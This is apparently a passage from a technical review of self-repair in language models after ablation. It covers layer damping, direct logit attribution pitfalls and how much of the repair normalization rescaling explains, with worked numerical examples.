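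Ahmad and colleagues argue that all self-repair happens because ablation releases influences that are already active. Rushing and Nanda had considered a single clear mechanism unlikely because repair varied so much between tokens. The graded experiments provide good evidence that many responses work this way, and variation in dose could explain some of the apparent noise. But the case for a single explanation is incomplete, because Ahmad and colleagues didn't measure what share of D − T the selected units account for. They also acknowledge that they can't rule out components that are unconnected to the signal in the ordinary run and activate only after an ablation.

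### What neighbouring layers do in the ordinary run

Adjacent layers tend to write in opposite directions, which is further evidence that opposition can exist without damage. Patrawala and colleagues tested whether the earlier layer causes this opposition by scaling its output by factors from zero to two before the next layer read it. In Llama 3.1 8B, the next layer's opposition grew almost linearly with the earlier layer's output. When they removed that output entirely, the next layer often wrote in the direction the missing output would have had.

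That last result looks like active repair, but Dam and Gopalakrishnan provide a way to explain it without a special response. They split what a layer writes along the previous layer's output into three parts:

net writing = attention + co-writing − damping

Co-writing is what the MLP writes in that direction when the previous output is absent from its input. Damping is how much less it writes there because the previous output is present. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, co-writing averaged 0.208 of the size of the previous output and damping averaged 0.336, so the MLP's contribution was −0.128 in the ordinary run. When the researchers removed the previous output from the MLP's input, the damping stopped and the contribution rose to +0.208.

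This opposition develops during training. In OLMo-1B, damping grew from almost zero to 0.304 while co-writing stayed between 0.120 and 0.175. Adjacent layers began to oppose each other once damping outweighed the other two parts. The model learned this damping from ordinary text, and the damping operates whether or not a researcher removes anything.

Patrawala and colleagues also found that the next layer almost completely cancels some directions in the previous output and strengthens others, which they interpret as selective correction. But Dam and Gopalakrishnan found a similar pattern on the same model and text when they used the layer's output at a different token, so the pattern is weak evidence that the next layer responds specifically to the output it has just received. As noted for Chinchilla 7B, general opposition of this kind can look like self-repair, but its size in logits is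 unknown.

### When the direct effect itself misleads

*An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* shows the same problem in the small model GELU-4L, where six heads in layer 2 remove most of what one head in layer 0 wrote. The researchers constructed four prompts on which the layer 0 head, judging by its direct effect, seems to support the right word. One ends with "either on the top or on the", and the model correctly prefers "bottom" to "top".

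But when the researchers replaced the head's input with unrelated text, its apparent contribution to the choice hardly changed. The head therefore can't be using the prompt's content to favour "bottom". Its output happens to point partly in the direction that favours "bottom", and later heads remove most of that output before the model makes its prediction.

In this case, D and T depend on the choice of ablation. Suppose the head writes 1 logit in favour of "bottom" and later heads remove 0.9. If the head has no other influence, zero ablation gives D = 1, T = 0.1 and a repair fraction of 0.9, although most of the contribution never reached the output. A replacement from unrelated text writes nearly the same logit, so D and T would both be close to zero. The head falsely appears important under zero ablation, or when a researcher uses the ordinary direct effect to approximate D.

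If a component's large direct effect disappears under resample ablation, the component may be writing a fairly constant value that has little to do with the prompt. Measuring how much of its output remains in later layers can show whether the direct effect describes anything that reaches the prediction.

### Why 4.5% and 30% are different quantities

Ahmad and colleagues also tested whether changes in the normalization scale could explain why the later units' contributions rose. They examined one neuron in each of Llama, Gemma and Qwen on 50 pairs per model. If g is the ordinary scale divided by the altered one and E₀ is the neuron's contribution in the ordinary run, rescaling alone would change the contribution by

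(g − 1) · E₀

Rescaling could account for the largest share of the actual rise, 4.5%, in the Qwen neuron on true statements at dose −7. The scale had grown, so g was 0.89, and E₀ was −2.86, which gives a rise of about 0.31 logits out of the actual 6.94. At dose −1, the highest share for any of the three neurons was 0.6%. In half of the cases the researchers tabulated, rescaling would have changed the contribution in the wrong direction.

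The 4.5% figure doesn't contradict Rushing and Nanda's estimate of around 30%, because the two are different ratios. Their 30% is the effect of rescaling on the whole remaining logit, divided by the direct effect of the ablated head. The 4.5% is the effect of rescaling on one later unit's contribution, divided by the total rise in that contribution.

The same ablation can produce both kinds of percentage. In the earlier example with a logit of 10 and a rescaling ratio of 1.02, rescaling offset 18% of a direct effect of 1. Suppose a later counterweight also responds, and its contribution rises from −0.5 logits to −0.1. Rescaling alone would have changed −0.5 to −0.51, so it explains none of the rise of 0.4. Normalization can therefore account for a substantial part of the total repair but almost none of a particular unit's response.

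The interventions also differ. Deleting a head usually shortens the residual stream, but reversing a core neuron's signal replaces its output with one that, at large doses, is bigger than the original. In Gemma and Qwen, the stream grew longer on true statements, so normalization reduced the remaining logits. The 4.5% limit therefore can't be applied to an ordinary ablation.
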